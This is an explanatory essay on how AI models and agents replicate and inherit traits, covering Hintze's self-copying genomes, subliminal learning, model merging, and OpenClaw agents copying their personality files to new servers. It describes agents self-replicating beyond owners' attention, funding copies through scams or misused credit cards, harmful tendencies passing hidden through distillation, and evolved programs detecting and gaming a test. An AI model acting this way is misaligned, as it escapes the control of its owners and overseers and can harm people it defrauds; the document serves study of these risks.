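Better copying is a narrow kind of adaptation. Hintze also tested whether a text genome could adapt to a task, using a small game. Blocks fall towards an agent that has four sensors with a blind spot between them. The agent has to catch narrow blocks and dodge wide ones. It can't distinguish the two from a single sensor reading, so it has to remember earlier readings. Its controller, a string of 64 letters in the genome, determines how it moves and what it stores in memory. A random controller handles about half of the 80 test cases correctly, and the best controller without memory handles 77.5 per cent.

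Hintze followed a single lineage. At each step, the parent produced 20 offspring, and of those that could reproduce, the one that played the block-catching game best became the next parent. After eight steps, the lineage had beaten the best memoryless controller. At step 107, after 75 minutes on one GPU, it played perfectly. Hintze warns that someone could use the same method to select a small replicator that exploits a security flaw.

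A model that memorises its genome well hardly ever changes the controller, so the training script introduced variation by training it on eight versions of the genome, with about one controller letter in sixteen replaced at random. The model learned to vary the controller letters and copy everything else faithfully. Each offspring differed from its parent in about four of the 64 controller letters, and on average 16 of the 20 offspring matched the parent everywhere else. Hintze compares this to disease-causing bacteria in which a few stretches of DNA mutate much faster than the rest.

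However, the language model did not speed up the search, since 30 simulated lineages improved at about the same pace when an ordinary program mutated the 64 letters. The experiment shows that a text copied by a language model can carry an adaptation from parent to offspring, but not that language models are good at finding adaptations. It included only one lineage copied by a language model.

In biology, drift is random change in traits that selection ignores, and two other lineages show how much drift can occur. One carried an abridged short story by Ambrose Bierce in its comments, while selection favoured copying that was accurate and used few resources. The resources needed for a copy fell more than 20,000-fold, and the story lost its title and shrank from 2,141 bytes to 1,282. The model also lost its attention layer, which relates words in a text to one another, because a table listing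 the character at each position is enough to reproduce one fixed text.

The other lineage carried 100 facts, each a question with its answer. The ancestor could answer every question, but only after extra training, because a model that had only memorised the genome could copy every fact line without answering any of the questions. Selection never depended on the answers. After 300 steps, 26 of the fact lines had mutated and the lineage answered 84 questions correctly.

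The copying machinery itself drifted in the block-catching lineage, where selection depended only on the game score. A mutation at step 2 doubled the resources needed to make a copy. Another at step 97 damaged the part that varies the controller, which could then no longer write three of its twelve letters, leaving the lineage fewer ways to change. The lineage still went on to play perfectly.

### When the weights are the genome

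Organisms did much worse at the same game when Hintze reversed the roles and had them pass on weights. A model with 10,761 weights writes a text containing a controller and a program that copies the weights. The program changes a few weights at random as it copies them, then saves the result as the child. The child uses the inherited weights to write its own text. An error in the parent's text can affect how well the parent plays or how it builds the child, but the child does not inherit the error.

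Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 organisms at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations. The expected number of changed weights per copy is the mutation rate times 10,761, and the share of copies with no change can be calculated from that number.

| Chance that a given weight changes | Expected changes per copy | Copies with no change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) | 1.08 | 34% |
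| 3 in 100,000 (3·10⁻⁵) | 0.32 | 72% |
| 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) | 0.11 | 90% |
| 3 in a million (3·10⁻⁶) | 0.03 | 97% |

Many of these changes have no effect, since a small shift in one weight often doesn't change the text the model produces. But even at the lowest rate, a line of descent that lasted all 5,000 generations would accumulate about 160 changes.

The ancestor handled half of the test cases correctly. At every rate, the organisms that could still reproduce improved on this and then stalled, at an average of 57 to 60 per cent. They stalled because a mutation that alters the text usually damages the copying program, whose code takes up 1,430 of the 2,030 characters. The controller takes up the other 600. Selection was strong, since each additional correct case raised an organism's expected number of offspring by 20 per cent.

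At the highest rate, most populations died out. Hintze calls this mutational meltdown, meaning that harmful mutations accumulate faster than selection removes them. Virologists sometimes use the term for crossing the error threshold, as in *Quasispecies Theory and the Behavior of RNA Viruses*. Small populations without sex are especially prone to meltdown. In some generation, the least damaged members may by chance leave no offspring, and the rest can recover the lost version only through a reverse mutation. Biologists call this Muller's ratchet. *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* points out that the ratchet occurs only in finite populations, whereas an error threshold can exist even in an infinite one. Hintze's populations might therefore have lasted longer with thousands of members instead of 100.

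Twelve populations at the highest rate survived differently, by no longer mutating their weights. For 20 generations, no child's weights differed from its parent's, although about two in three children should have had a change. Nearly all of the populations' working members had come to write "#0" in the middle of the line that mutates the weights. Python treats everything after a "#" as a comment, so the program still copied the weights but didn't change them. This change arose independently in all 12 populations.

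A mutation that stops further mutation spreads because it protects its carriers' children from harmful changes. Suppose two thirds of an ordinary organism's children carry a changed weight, and a third of those cannot reproduce. The organism then loses 22 per cent of its children in every generation to mutation, while an equally good player that has stopped mutating loses none. After ten generations, the ratio of non-mutating to mutating organisms has grown about twelvefold. A better controller might make up for the loss, but only if it appears before the non-mutating line takes over. Once the whole population has stopped mutating, its members make exact copies, like those of an ordinary weights file, and the population no longer adapts.

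Hintze tried to prevent this by barring any child identical to its parent from reproducing. All 80 populations under this rule died out. At the lowest mutation rate, they died out because 97 of every 100 children would be identical to their parents and so unable to reproduce.

These results count against evolution by random changes to weights, but they don't rule it out. One mutation method changed all the weights alike, while the successful text genome had a mechanism that varied the controller but not the code. The two experiments also selected parents differently, so the choice of copied unit may explain only part of the difference in results. Hintze leaves open whether someone could design a weights-based replicator that varies only what it can safely vary. He tried a few other model sizes and ways of encoding the controller, each in a single population, and none solved the problem.

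### Programs that shorten their own copying code

When the code that does the copying takes up most of a genome, it is a large target for mutations. Experiments with much simpler replicators show that evolution can shrink this code. These replicators are ordinary computer programs with no neural network. Each program is both replicator and interactor, because the code that gets copied is also the code that runs.

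Schmidgall summarises the two best-known systems, Tierra and Avida. In Tierra, from the early 1990s, thousands of different programs evolved from one ancestor. Some became parasites that used other programs' copying code, and others then exploited the parasites. In Avida, each program has its own protected memory and runs faster if it can perform logical operations. People wrote the first replicators in both systems, but *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) recounts later experiments in which copying arose from random code.

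Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, added tasks to a system of this kind. They filled a computer's memory with 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes each. In each round the system joined pairs of programs end to end, ran each joined pair and split it again. A program reproduced if the code happened to copy it over its partner. Each program was also given an arithmetic problem, and solving it raised the program's chance of being paired from 30 per cent to as much as 100 per cent.

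The first copiers needed all 32 bytes for copying. As they spread, the number of solved problems fell. A more compact copier later took over, using a single processor instruction that copies a whole block of memory. It needed only a few bytes, survived mutations better and had room left for arithmetic. It took over even when there were no problems to solve, but did so sooner when there were. Cicala and colleagues averaged these results over 100 runs, so they are much more reliable than Hintze's results from single lineages. When they removed the block-copy instruction, a different compact copier evolved, though more slowly.

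The researchers penalised programs for running long during the arithmetic test, and a minority of populations also evolved code that stopped early only during the test. These programs detected the test from the input number, which is almost always above zero during the test and always zero during copying.

Programs that had to evolve their own copying did not become better at arithmetic. Programs solved more of the hard problems when the system made exact copies for them, which left random mutation as the only source of variation and all 32 bytes free for the task. Reliable outside copying can therefore help adaptation as long as something else supplies the variation.

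One system can also contain two copied units. Guttenberg and Rosa (2021), in *Bootstrapping of memetic from genetic evolution via inter-agent selection pressures*, placed small neural networks on a grid where they exchanged messages. The two units were the networks' weights, which the simulation copied and mutated, and the messages, which the networks repeated or altered. When networks whose messages attracted attention left more copies of themselves, messages spread accurately and new ones kept appearing. Without that pressure, a fixed set of messages took over. When the networks then learned to control a simulated two-legged walker, the messages neither helped nor hindered them. Guttenberg and Rosa suspect this was partly because what a network learned about walking could not affect its messages.

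### Teaching a child what the parent knows

The tiny models in the other experiments contain little information beyond their genomes. A practical language model contains far more than it could write into a genome, so Hintze tested inheritance by teaching, using Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights that Alibaba had trained on about 36 trillion tokens.

He first fine-tuned the parent to output a genome that Claude had helped write. The genome's code collected text from the parent and created a child with the same design but random weights. It then trained the child to match the parent's probabilities for each next token, a method called distillation that developers also use in ordinary work. Every so often, the child also trained on the genome itself.

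The child learned the genome long before it learned much else. After about a billion tokens, most of the genomes it produced worked, and many were exact. After 2 billion, it beat guessing on seven standard tests by only about a third as much as its parent did. For example, if the parent scored 64 per cent on a four-choice test, where guessing gives 25 per cent, the child would score about 38 per cent.

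The child kept more of the facts that its parent gave with high confidence, and it agreed with the parent most on text that resembled the parent's own output. More training might help, but it is unclear how much. The curve that fits best levels off at about 41 per cent of the parent's margin, but a rising straight line fits the measurements about equally well. A child trained on 2 billion tokens has had only 1/18,000 of the text that Alibaba used to train the parent.

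Hintze measured only the children, although one child's genome was used to train a grandchild. If every generation kept a third of its parent's margin, grandchildren would keep a ninth of the original and great-grandchildren a twenty-seventh. The real losses could be smaller or larger, but he expects each generation to lose some of the margin. Selection would have to make up for that loss before it could improve anything.

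It would also need a population to work on. Training one child on 2 billion tokens takes about two days on a rented H200, an advanced data-centre GPU, and costs 100 to 200 dollars. Hintze estimates that training a hundred children on 10 billion tokens each would take about four and a half years on one high-end consumer graphics card. A company with thousands of GPUs could do it much faster.

A model like Qwen3-0.6B also could not have started such a lineage by itself, because it was too small to write a working genome. The smallest model that wrote one has 27 billion weights, 45 times as many. Training a child of that size takes about 45 times as much computing per token, so even 2 billion tokens would take about 90 days on the same H200, if the model fit in its memory.

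## Inheritance through training: fine-tuning, merging and learning from another model's output

In Hintze's teaching experiment, child models that started from random weights lost much of what their parent had learned. Most developers avoid that loss by starting from an already trained model. They can train it further, combine its weights with those of a related model, or train a second model on its outputs. All three methods produce heritable variation, which simply copying a weights file does not.

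### What a fine-tuned model inherits

Fine-tuning begins with an exact copy of the parent's weights. The developer collects examples of the desired behaviour, such as customers' questions with polite answers. A training program makes the model predict each answer, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that answer more likely. After many steps, the developer saves the result as a new file.

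A fine-tuned model starts with everything its parent had, and it usually keeps the abilities that the new examples don't disturb. Others can fade without anyone intending it. For example, a model fine-tuned only on English emails may get worse at Portuguese, because nothing in the training penalises that decline.

Many developers use a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the parent's weights and trains a small set of corrections, the adapter. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give the formula:

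*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*)*BA*

Here *W*₀ is one of the parent's tables of weights, *B* and *A* are two narrow tables that training fills in, the rank *r* is their width, and α scales the correction. If *W*₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million weights. A rank-8 adapter changes that table using 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 per cent as many. The difference between parent and child can therefore be stored as a small separate file, which is useless without the parent.

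Fine-tuning differs from genetic inheritance in two ways. First, whatever a model learns in fine-tuning is in the file that people copy, so its descendants inherit it. A blacksmith's children are not born with his strong arms, because exercise doesn't rewrite the DNA in his sperm. Second, developers can train a model towards a chosen goal, such as being better at mathematics, whereas genetic mutations arise whether or not they would help. One round of training can make a change that might take random mutation and selection thousands of generations. Selection still plays a part, because developers often train several versions and keep one, and other people then decide which published models to build on.

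### Family trees on Hugging Face

Developers publish many of their models on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can download them. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of 1.86 million models on the site and rebuilt their family trees from tags in which developers name the model they started from. One IBM model, Granite 3.1, had 146 descendants in a tree of five generations. Thirteen of its eighteen children were compressed versions that left no descendants, and all the later generations came from two of its five fine-tuned children. Some other families ran to nearly 40 generations.

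To measure resemblance between models, Laufer and colleagues treated each model's metadata, a short record of its licence, languages, task and other tags, as its DNA. They counted the terms in each record, gave rare terms more weight, and scored each pair of records from 0 (no terms in common) to 1 (the same terms in the same proportions). They used only fine-tuned models for this analysis, so that each child had one parent.

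Models from the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did, as relatives do in biology. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, which random mutation would not produce. If a parent has 100 tags and each child changes ten of them at random, each child shares 90 tags with the parent, but two siblings share only about 81. The real families were closer to a case where every child changes the same ten tags in the same way, so siblings share all 100 tags with each other but only 90 with the parent.

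The licence tag changed in 15 per cent of 320,065 parent-child pairs. When licences were placed in a single order, running broadly from restrictive to permissive, 84 per cent of those changes were towards the permissive end, compared with about half expected if changes were random. Child models also had fewer language tags than their parents, usually keeping English, and their documentation was about half as long.

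This is good evidence that developers alter models in similar directions, but little evidence of what the models inherit. A licence tag has no effect on a model's output, and anyone can change it without changing the weights. Siblings may also look alike because software filled in their records. About 30 per cent of derived models have documentation marked as automatically generated. The trees also leave out any descent that a developer did not record.

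Newer studies have more records but face the same difficulty. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) draws on 2,556,240 models and checks several parts of each record for a named parent. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses about three million recorded links to study how models that handle both images and text arose in families of language models. A founder effect occurs when a population descends from a few individuals and shares their traits, whether or not the traits were useful. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) tries to infer descent, but assumes each model has one parent and no ancestor is missing. Neither assumption holds on a public site, where some models are merged from more than one parent and some ancestors were never published.

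People also make little use of models with long lines of descent. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21 per cent of downloads to fine-tuned models, but only 7 per cent to models that developers had altered in two or more rounds.

### Merging the weights of two models

A model can have more than one parent. The blogger chrissarmstrong gives the example of two versions of one base model, one fine-tuned for mathematics and the other for coding. Merging them can produce a model that is good at both, without further training.

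The simplest method averages the two files weight by weight. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.58 in the mathematics model and 0.50 in the coding model. The average is 0.54, so the child inherits half of the change. If the weight were instead 0.42 in the coding model, the average would be 0.50 and both changes would disappear. Other methods add each parent's full changes to the base, which would give 0.58 in the first case but still cancel the changes in the second.

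Merging usually requires parent models that share a base model. Two models trained separately can store the same skill in different places, so the weights at a given position serve unrelated functions, and averaging them would not preserve the skill.

Laufer and colleagues compare merging to sexual reproduction, and they found it considerably rarer than the other ways of deriving a model. Unlike sexual reproduction, merging can combine more than two parents, or a model and its own grandparent. A more important difference for evolution is that a child inherits a parent's version of a gene whole, not averaged with the other parent's, so a version with no visible effect in one generation can show its effect in the next. If models in a population merged in random pairs by averaging their weights, each round would halve the variance of every weight. After ten rounds, about a thousandth of the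 original variance would be left for selection to act on. Further fine-tuning, or merging methods that keep changes whole, would have to replace the lost variation.

### Learning from another model's output

In distillation, the parent is called the teacher and the child the student. The student learns from the teacher's answers or, as in Hintze's experiment, from its probabilities, but receives none of its weights. The probabilities carry more information than the answers. A teacher might give "Paris" a probability of 90 per cent as the next word and "Lyon" 6 per cent, while a sample of its text would usually contain only "Paris".

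The student can be smaller than the teacher, have a different design and learn from many teachers at once. Chatbot text published online, including text written in a persona, can also enter the training data of later models without anyone planning it. One would expect the student to pick up what the outputs contain and miss whatever the teacher was never asked about.

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an exception, which they called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a preference for an animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed any output that referred to the animal. A student model trained on the rest came to prefer the animal too. The effect also occurred with computer code and written reasoning, and a general tendency towards harmful behaviour could pass to the student in the same way.

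van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment and extended it. Each teacher was a copy of an openly released model with a prompt naming its favourite animal, actor or politician. It produced 30,000 number sequences, of which the researchers kept 10,000 that passed a format check. They trained a fresh copy of the same model on these, and a control copy on numbers from a teacher without the prompt. With a Qwen model and Donald Trump as the favourite, the student named Trump in about 78 per cent of its answers, against 0.06 per cent for the control.

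That was an extreme case. Students trained on numbers from teacher models that favored elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the controls did. Preferences transferred more weakly through chess moves than through numbers, and Mistral's Ministral 8B showed almost no effect.

In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a teacher model's altered behaviour passed to students trained only on harmless data. They tested the models on 100 prompts from a benchmark of harmful requests. The transfer ratio was 0.25 to 0.32 for a Llama model with a more strongly altered teacher, and up to 0.61 for a Qwen model.

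### Why the numbers are not a message

Someone who reads the sentence "owls are the best animals" can pass it to any person or model that understands English. A teacher model's preference is harder to read from the number sequences it generates. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the numbers of a teacher model that preferred pandas from those of a control, and it did barely better than chance.

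Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. A prompt about owls shifts the model's activations, the values it computes while processing text. The shift makes the model more likely to write "owl" and, for reasons peculiar to that model, slightly more likely to write certain numbers. A student model with the same base can fit those numbers by learning the same shift, which also gives it the preference for owls. In an unrelated model, the same numbers may correspond to a different shift or to none.

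A reader who knows only the numbers therefore cannot tell what the student will inherit. After training, the teacher and student share a change in how they compute, even though the text that produced it in the student is unrelated to owls.

The explanation implies that traits should pass only when teacher and student share a base model, and Cloud and colleagues' attempts to pass them between different models mostly failed. They also proved that if the two models have the same starting weights, then under certain conditions a small enough training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any data, cannot move the student away from the teacher. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that shared starting weights are required.

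*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this with small Pythia models that differed in their random starting weights, the order of their original training data, or both. It counted the students that had a stronger preference for the target animal than any control student had.

| Teacher and student | Share of students above every control | Median gain among those students |
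|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

A shared base is therefore not necessary, although it makes a great difference when the training data are numbers. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead, preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and a shared base gave no consistent advantage. This route is less hidden, however, because those probabilities can include the teacher's raised probability for the animal's name.

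It is also unclear how often subliminal learning would happen in ordinary development. Nief and colleagues found that it peaked at certain LoRA adapter ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. At the best rank, a student trained under Qwen's standard prompt named wolves 50 per cent of the time with that prompt and 13 per cent without it, compared with 9 per cent for the original model. Nief and colleagues call the effect an artefact of LoRA. This seems too strong, since Tang and colleagues produced it in a small model while training all the weights, but there is still good evidence that the effect is fragile.

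### Traits over many generations

The effect matters for evolution only if it can be repeated down a lineage. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a Qwen model until they mentioned owls in every answer about animals. Each then wrote numbers to train a fresh copy of the original model, which wrote numbers to train the next fresh copy, and so on for ten generations. The rate of owl mentions fell to 55.6 per cent in the first generation and 21.1 per cent in the tenth. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

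The trait could also be present without showing. When Vo and colleagues removed the standard prompt, the tenth-generation students did not mention owls in any of 180 answers, yet their activations were shifted in the same direction as the first teachers'. Adding the shift from one of these students to the original model made it mention owls, even without the prompt. Biologists call this a difference between genotype and phenotype. For example, a person can carry a gene for a condition, show no sign of it and still have children who do. Vo and colleagues did not test whether a student that never mentions owls can pass the preference on.

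These figures come from only three lineages, and the researchers chose two of them because their teachers produced many usable number sequences. Eight teachers made with the same recipe all mentioned owls every time, but the share of their output that passed the filter ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 per cent.

Traits expressed openly in the training text also tend to hold steady or fade. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as superstition or contempt for humanity, then trained each generation on ordinary text from the one before. With documents as the training text, the trait grew clearly stronger in only 12 of 270 trials. Traits grew reliably only when they kept training the same weights to prefer the model's own recent answers over those of the original. When every generation restarted from the original weights, the growth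 mostly disappeared. A restart prevents each round from building on the weights of the last, so the model inherits only what the new training text can teach again.

A more general limit on repeated learning from outputs is model collapse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models degrade when they are trained repeatedly on data generated by earlier models. One cause is that sampling can miss rare material. Suppose a model uses a certain phrase in one text out of 1,000, and its successor learns from 1,000 of its texts. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them contains the phrase, which leaves the successor no example to learn from. If each model reproduces exactly the frequencies it has seen, there is about an 84 per cent chance that the phrase will have vanished after ten generations. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*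 (2024) compares this kind of loss to genetic drift.

Later work found that mixing in human-written data can prevent collapse, much as migrants from the mainland can bring lost genes back to an island population. A lineage trained only on its own outputs would have no outside source from which to recover what it had lost.

### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders have a formula for how far a trait will move when they choose which animals to mate. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) gives it as *R* = *Sh*², or in the more familiar order:

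*R* = *h*²*S*

The selection differential *S* is the trait's average among the chosen parents minus its average in the whole population. The response *R* is the change in the average from one generation to the next. The heritability *h*² is the share of the trait's variance that comes from inherited differences.

Suppose a thousand fine-tuned versions of one model take a test that scores flattery from 0 to 100, and they average 40. Developers build the next generation from the hundred versions that users like best, which average 60, so *S* is 20. If *h*² is 0.3, *R* is 6 and the next generation averages 46. If *h*² is 0.9, it averages 58. If the scores differed only because developers used different prompts, *h*² is zero and the average stays at 40, however strongly users prefer flattery.

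A heritability of 0.3 would not be unusual in biology. *Heritability in Morphological Robot Evolution* (2021) cites values of up to about 0.30 for behaviour and an average of 0.46 for bodily form. Researchers would have to measure heritability for families of AI models.

One way to estimate *h*², used in animal breeding and in the robot study, is to plot children's scores against their parents' and take the slope of the line. If parents that differ by 10 points have children that differ by 3 on average, *h*² is about 0.3. For merged models, the horizontal axis would show the parents' average. All models would need to take the same test under the same prompt, since an inherited trait can disappear when the prompt changes. The sample would also need to include children that developers made but never published.

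Deliberate training makes heritability harder to estimate. Suppose every developer in the flattery example also adds training data that raises the score by 5 points. The average then rises by 11 instead of 6, and dividing 11 by 20 overstates the heritability as 0.55. The slope avoids this error as long as the added data raises every child's score by the same amount. It fails if developers who start from flattering models also choose flattering data, because the children would then resemble their parents for a reason unrelated to the inherited weights. An experiment could prevent this by randomly assigning training data to the children of many parents.

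None of the existing measurements meets these requirements. Laufer and colleagues compared tags, not behaviour. König and colleagues' transfer ratios are closer to a heritability, but they describe changes the researchers imposed on two teachers, whereas heritability describes differences within a population. If all members of a model family have the same trait in their weights, its heritability is zero even though every child inherits it. Similarly, people inherit having two legs, but almost none of the variation in their number of legs is genetic.

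The equation also requires inherited values and environmental influences to follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, as *An alternative to the breeder's and Lande's equations* (2013) points out. A population in which half the models always refuse a request and half never do is far from normally distributed.

### A pattern within the weights

Distillation can pass on a single preference without the teacher's other traits, so the whole weights file may be too large a unit of inheritance. In *Darwin's LLMs*, the blogger bturtel proposes that the replicators are "specific traits and patterns of weights" that make a model more likely to be copied. On this view, the model is their vehicle, as a deer is for its genes. The idea is useful only if someone can find such a pattern in a parent model and recognise it in the child.

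Blank and colleagues measured the average shift that a trait prompt caused in the teacher's activations and the average shift that training caused in the student's. The two shifts pointed in much the same direction. Adding the student's shift to the original model gave it the trait, and resetting the student's activations along that direction removed more than half of the trait. When they blocked the shift in the teacher while it was writing numbers, almost none of the trait passed to the student. The shifts for raccoon, rabbit, giraffe and frog preferences had no effect on the original model's favourite animal, and those preferences did not transfer.

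The weights contain something that corresponds to these shifts in the activations. Nief and colleagues broke adapters down into separate directions and found that, in adapters of rank below 64, the strongest direction alone reproduced most of the effect. Vo and colleagues followed a shift down a lineage. In a late layer, the tenth generation still had about 58 per cent of the first teacher's shift, while a control lineage with no ancestor that preferred owls had essentially none.

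So a pattern can be identified and tracked in at least one simple case, but Vo and colleagues could build their measure only because they had models they knew preferred owls. They also tried a direction that didn't require such models, built from the original model's responses to owl and dolphin prompts. The tenth-generation students scored positive on it, but they scored about as high on a decoy direction made from two sets of dolphin prompts. An inspector who did not know what to look for would have had trouble finding the preference for owls.

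Patterns also lack sharp boundaries. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up the teacher's trait along with related ones. A pattern is defined relative to a base model, so the same shift may have no counterpart in another model family. Skill at programming is also a far more complex trait than a favourite animal, and may not correspond to any single direction.

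The copied unit can be a single pattern or the whole file, depending on how the model inherits. A fine-tuned model starts with all of its parent's weights, so every pattern in a popular model spreads with it, including harmless quirks and hidden faults. The whole file is then one replicator, like the genome of an asexual organism. Merging can separate patterns that arose in the same model, but merging is rare. Distillation separates them much more thoroughly, because a student model may acquire one of its teacher's preferences and little else.

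A pattern must also affect how often it is copied before selection can favour it for its own sake. The preference for owls was passive in Dawkins's terms. It spread because researchers kept training new models on the numbers, and a stronger preference would have spread no faster. Flattery could be active if users prefer flattering models and developers then choose those models as parents or teachers.

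## Copying an agent's text files and prompts

A developer who wants a more flattering agent can train one, but it is much quicker to write "praise the user's ideas" in a text file that the model reads before it answers. Many agents get their character from files like this. The files have no effect until a model reads them, but they are tiny compared with the weights and the agent can usually edit them itself, so they are easy to copy and quick to change.

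### What makes one agent different from another

OpenClaw is a free, open-source program for running agents. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released it, under another name, in November 2025. It runs on the owner's computer or a rented server, and the owner instructs the agent through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. *ClawWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of active OpenClaw agents at more than 40,000.

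Each agent needs a model, which the owner either rents from a company such as Anthropic or runs locally. It also needs OpenClaw's code, which passes text to the model and carries out the commands that come back, such as sending an email. Anyone can download the code. What remains is a folder of text files that OpenClaw calls the workspace. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, a page of the program's documentation, describes the main ones:

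| File or folder | What it holds | When the model sees it |
|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | Personality, tone and limits | Every session |
| AGENTS.md | Operating rules, including how to use memory | Every session |
| USER.md | The owner's preferences and current projects | Every session |
| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts and decisions | Private sessions only, not group chats |
| memory/ | A log for each day | The agent should read the last two days' logs at the start |
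| skills/ | Instructions for particular tasks | When a task calls for them |

Two agents that run the same code on the same model differ mainly in their text files and prompts. These total about 50 kilobytes, while the weights of a model with 500 billion weights take up roughly a terabyte, or 20 million times as much. A slow home connection of 10 megabits per second can upload the files in 0.04 seconds but would need more than nine days to upload the weights.

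By default, OpenClaw gives the model at most 20,000 characters from any one of these files and 60,000 in total, and leaves out the rest. Someone who copies an overlong file copies all of it, but the omitted part has no effect unless the agent opens the file. In Dawkins's terms, that part is a passive replicator. The notes in MEMORY.md are active in some settings and not in others, much as liver and skin cells have the same genes but use different ones.

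OpenClaw stores passwords, account settings and records of past conversations outside the workspace, and its documentation advises owners to keep them out of it. A copied workspace therefore contains the agent's personality and notes but no means of paying for a model.

### Setting up the same agent twice

In March 2026 the blogger eggsyntax gave a harmless example of replication in *Personality Self-Replicators*. Alice tells her OpenClaw agent, BobClaw, to copy itself to the hosting company DigitalOcean. While she sleeps, BobClaw uses her account to create a server, downloads the OpenClaw code, copies over SOUL.md and its other personality files, and starts the program, so two agents with the same personality are now running.

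Alice asked for this copy and pays for its server. The same steps are more worrying if the owner has stopped paying attention or the agent moves to a server that no person controls. AISI's RepliBench had already covered agents that copy themselves without copying a model, under the label "API only". An API is the interface a program uses to send requests to a rented model.

One commenter objected to the word "personality", because an OpenClaw agent is a whole system of code, memory, prompts and model. eggsyntax replied that the model does not have to be replicated, and neither does most of the code, since anyone can download it. This seems right, because only the files in BobClaw's copy descend from BobClaw. The copy gets its code from a public website and its model from a company, and it would get the same ones if BobClaw had never existed.

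The new agent still needs a server and access to a model, and somebody has to pay for both, although some hosting companies offer small servers for free. In early 2026 people were experimenting with agents that tried to earn money through odd jobs, prediction markets and cryptocurrency, and many failed. An agent could also cover its costs through scams, or with a credit card that its owner had given it for something else.

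Several commenters doubted that agents could manage all this yet. One said that an effective agent needed a leading model, which was expensive to run, and that his own OpenClaw agent hardly did anything without asking permission. Another found that almost none of his agents could pass websites' bot tests. These are good reasons to doubt that an ordinary agent would start replicating unprompted, but they might not last. The first commenter expected openly released models to be good enough within six to nine months, and people can remove the safety training from those models.

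### Many cheap offspring

Because copying the files costs almost nothing, a parent agent can divide its money among many offspring. Ecologists use the term r-selected for species that produce many offspring and invest little in each. Oysters, for example, release millions of eggs and don't care for them, while elephants raise one calf at a time.

A commenter on eggsyntax's post considered an agent with one ether, a unit of cryptocurrency, which he took to be enough for about 500 million tokens. The agent can give it all to one child or split it equally among 100, leaving each with enough for 5 million tokens in which to become self-supporting. Current agents are bad at keeping control of their money. If each child has a 90 per cent chance of losing its share, a parent with one child has a 90 per cent chance of leaving no survivors. With 100 children, ten survive on average, and the chance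 that all fail is about 1 in 38,000.

This calculation assumes that the children fail independently. But they have the same files and usually the same model, so a trick that empties one child's wallet would probably work on the others. The children would be safer if their files differed, and an agent could do this by changing a few lines in each copy.

eggsyntax expected agents to spread by copying their files before models spread by copying their weights, because it takes less skill and because evolution can get started more easily. The post also expected less harm, comparing these agents to computer viruses that run scams, send spam and use up other people's computing power. A reply in the comments, apparently by eggsyntax, put the chance of serious harm in 2026 below 20 per cent, leaving aside scams that people start.

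When comparing the harms, eggsyntax assumes that a model able to copy its own weights would be advanced enough to make a takeover a real risk. That is plausible for the largest models, but in the Palisade test, two months after the post, a model with 27 billion weights copied itself through a chain of machines, and few people would consider that model a takeover risk. The targets were easy, so eggsyntax may still be right about which comes first. But the difference in harm looks smaller than eggsyntax suggests, at least for small models.

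### Passing on notes

A computer copies a text file as exactly as it copies a weights file, but an agent normally changes its text files between one copy and the next. Models forget everything between sessions, so Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, has the rule "If it's not in a file, it didn't happen." The lab's page *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes agents that needed email. They installed the software, got it working and wrote down the setup so that they could repeat it after a restart.

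A copy made after that day starts out with the email instructions. The agents' experience has become heritable, as it does when a developer fine-tunes a model, but through a few lines of text instead of training. Bau Lab also has an agent, Flux, that started in a conversation with another agent, Ash, without a person setting it up. Anything Flux took from Ash this way would be a retelling, and so less exact than a copied file.

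Text also tolerates change well. Almost any mutation in Hintze's simplest genome stopped it from reproducing, because the genome was computer code. If someone deletes a sentence from SOUL.md or misspells half the words, the agent will probably still run, and the model will usually interpret the text correctly.

*Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes a simulated evolution in Anthropic's October 2026 study of self-replicating models. Each agent passed its descendants notes on which strategies had worked and which had failed. The agents ran on Qwen3.5-9B, a small openly released model. They succeeded in 45 per cent of attempts in the first generation and 84 per cent in later ones.

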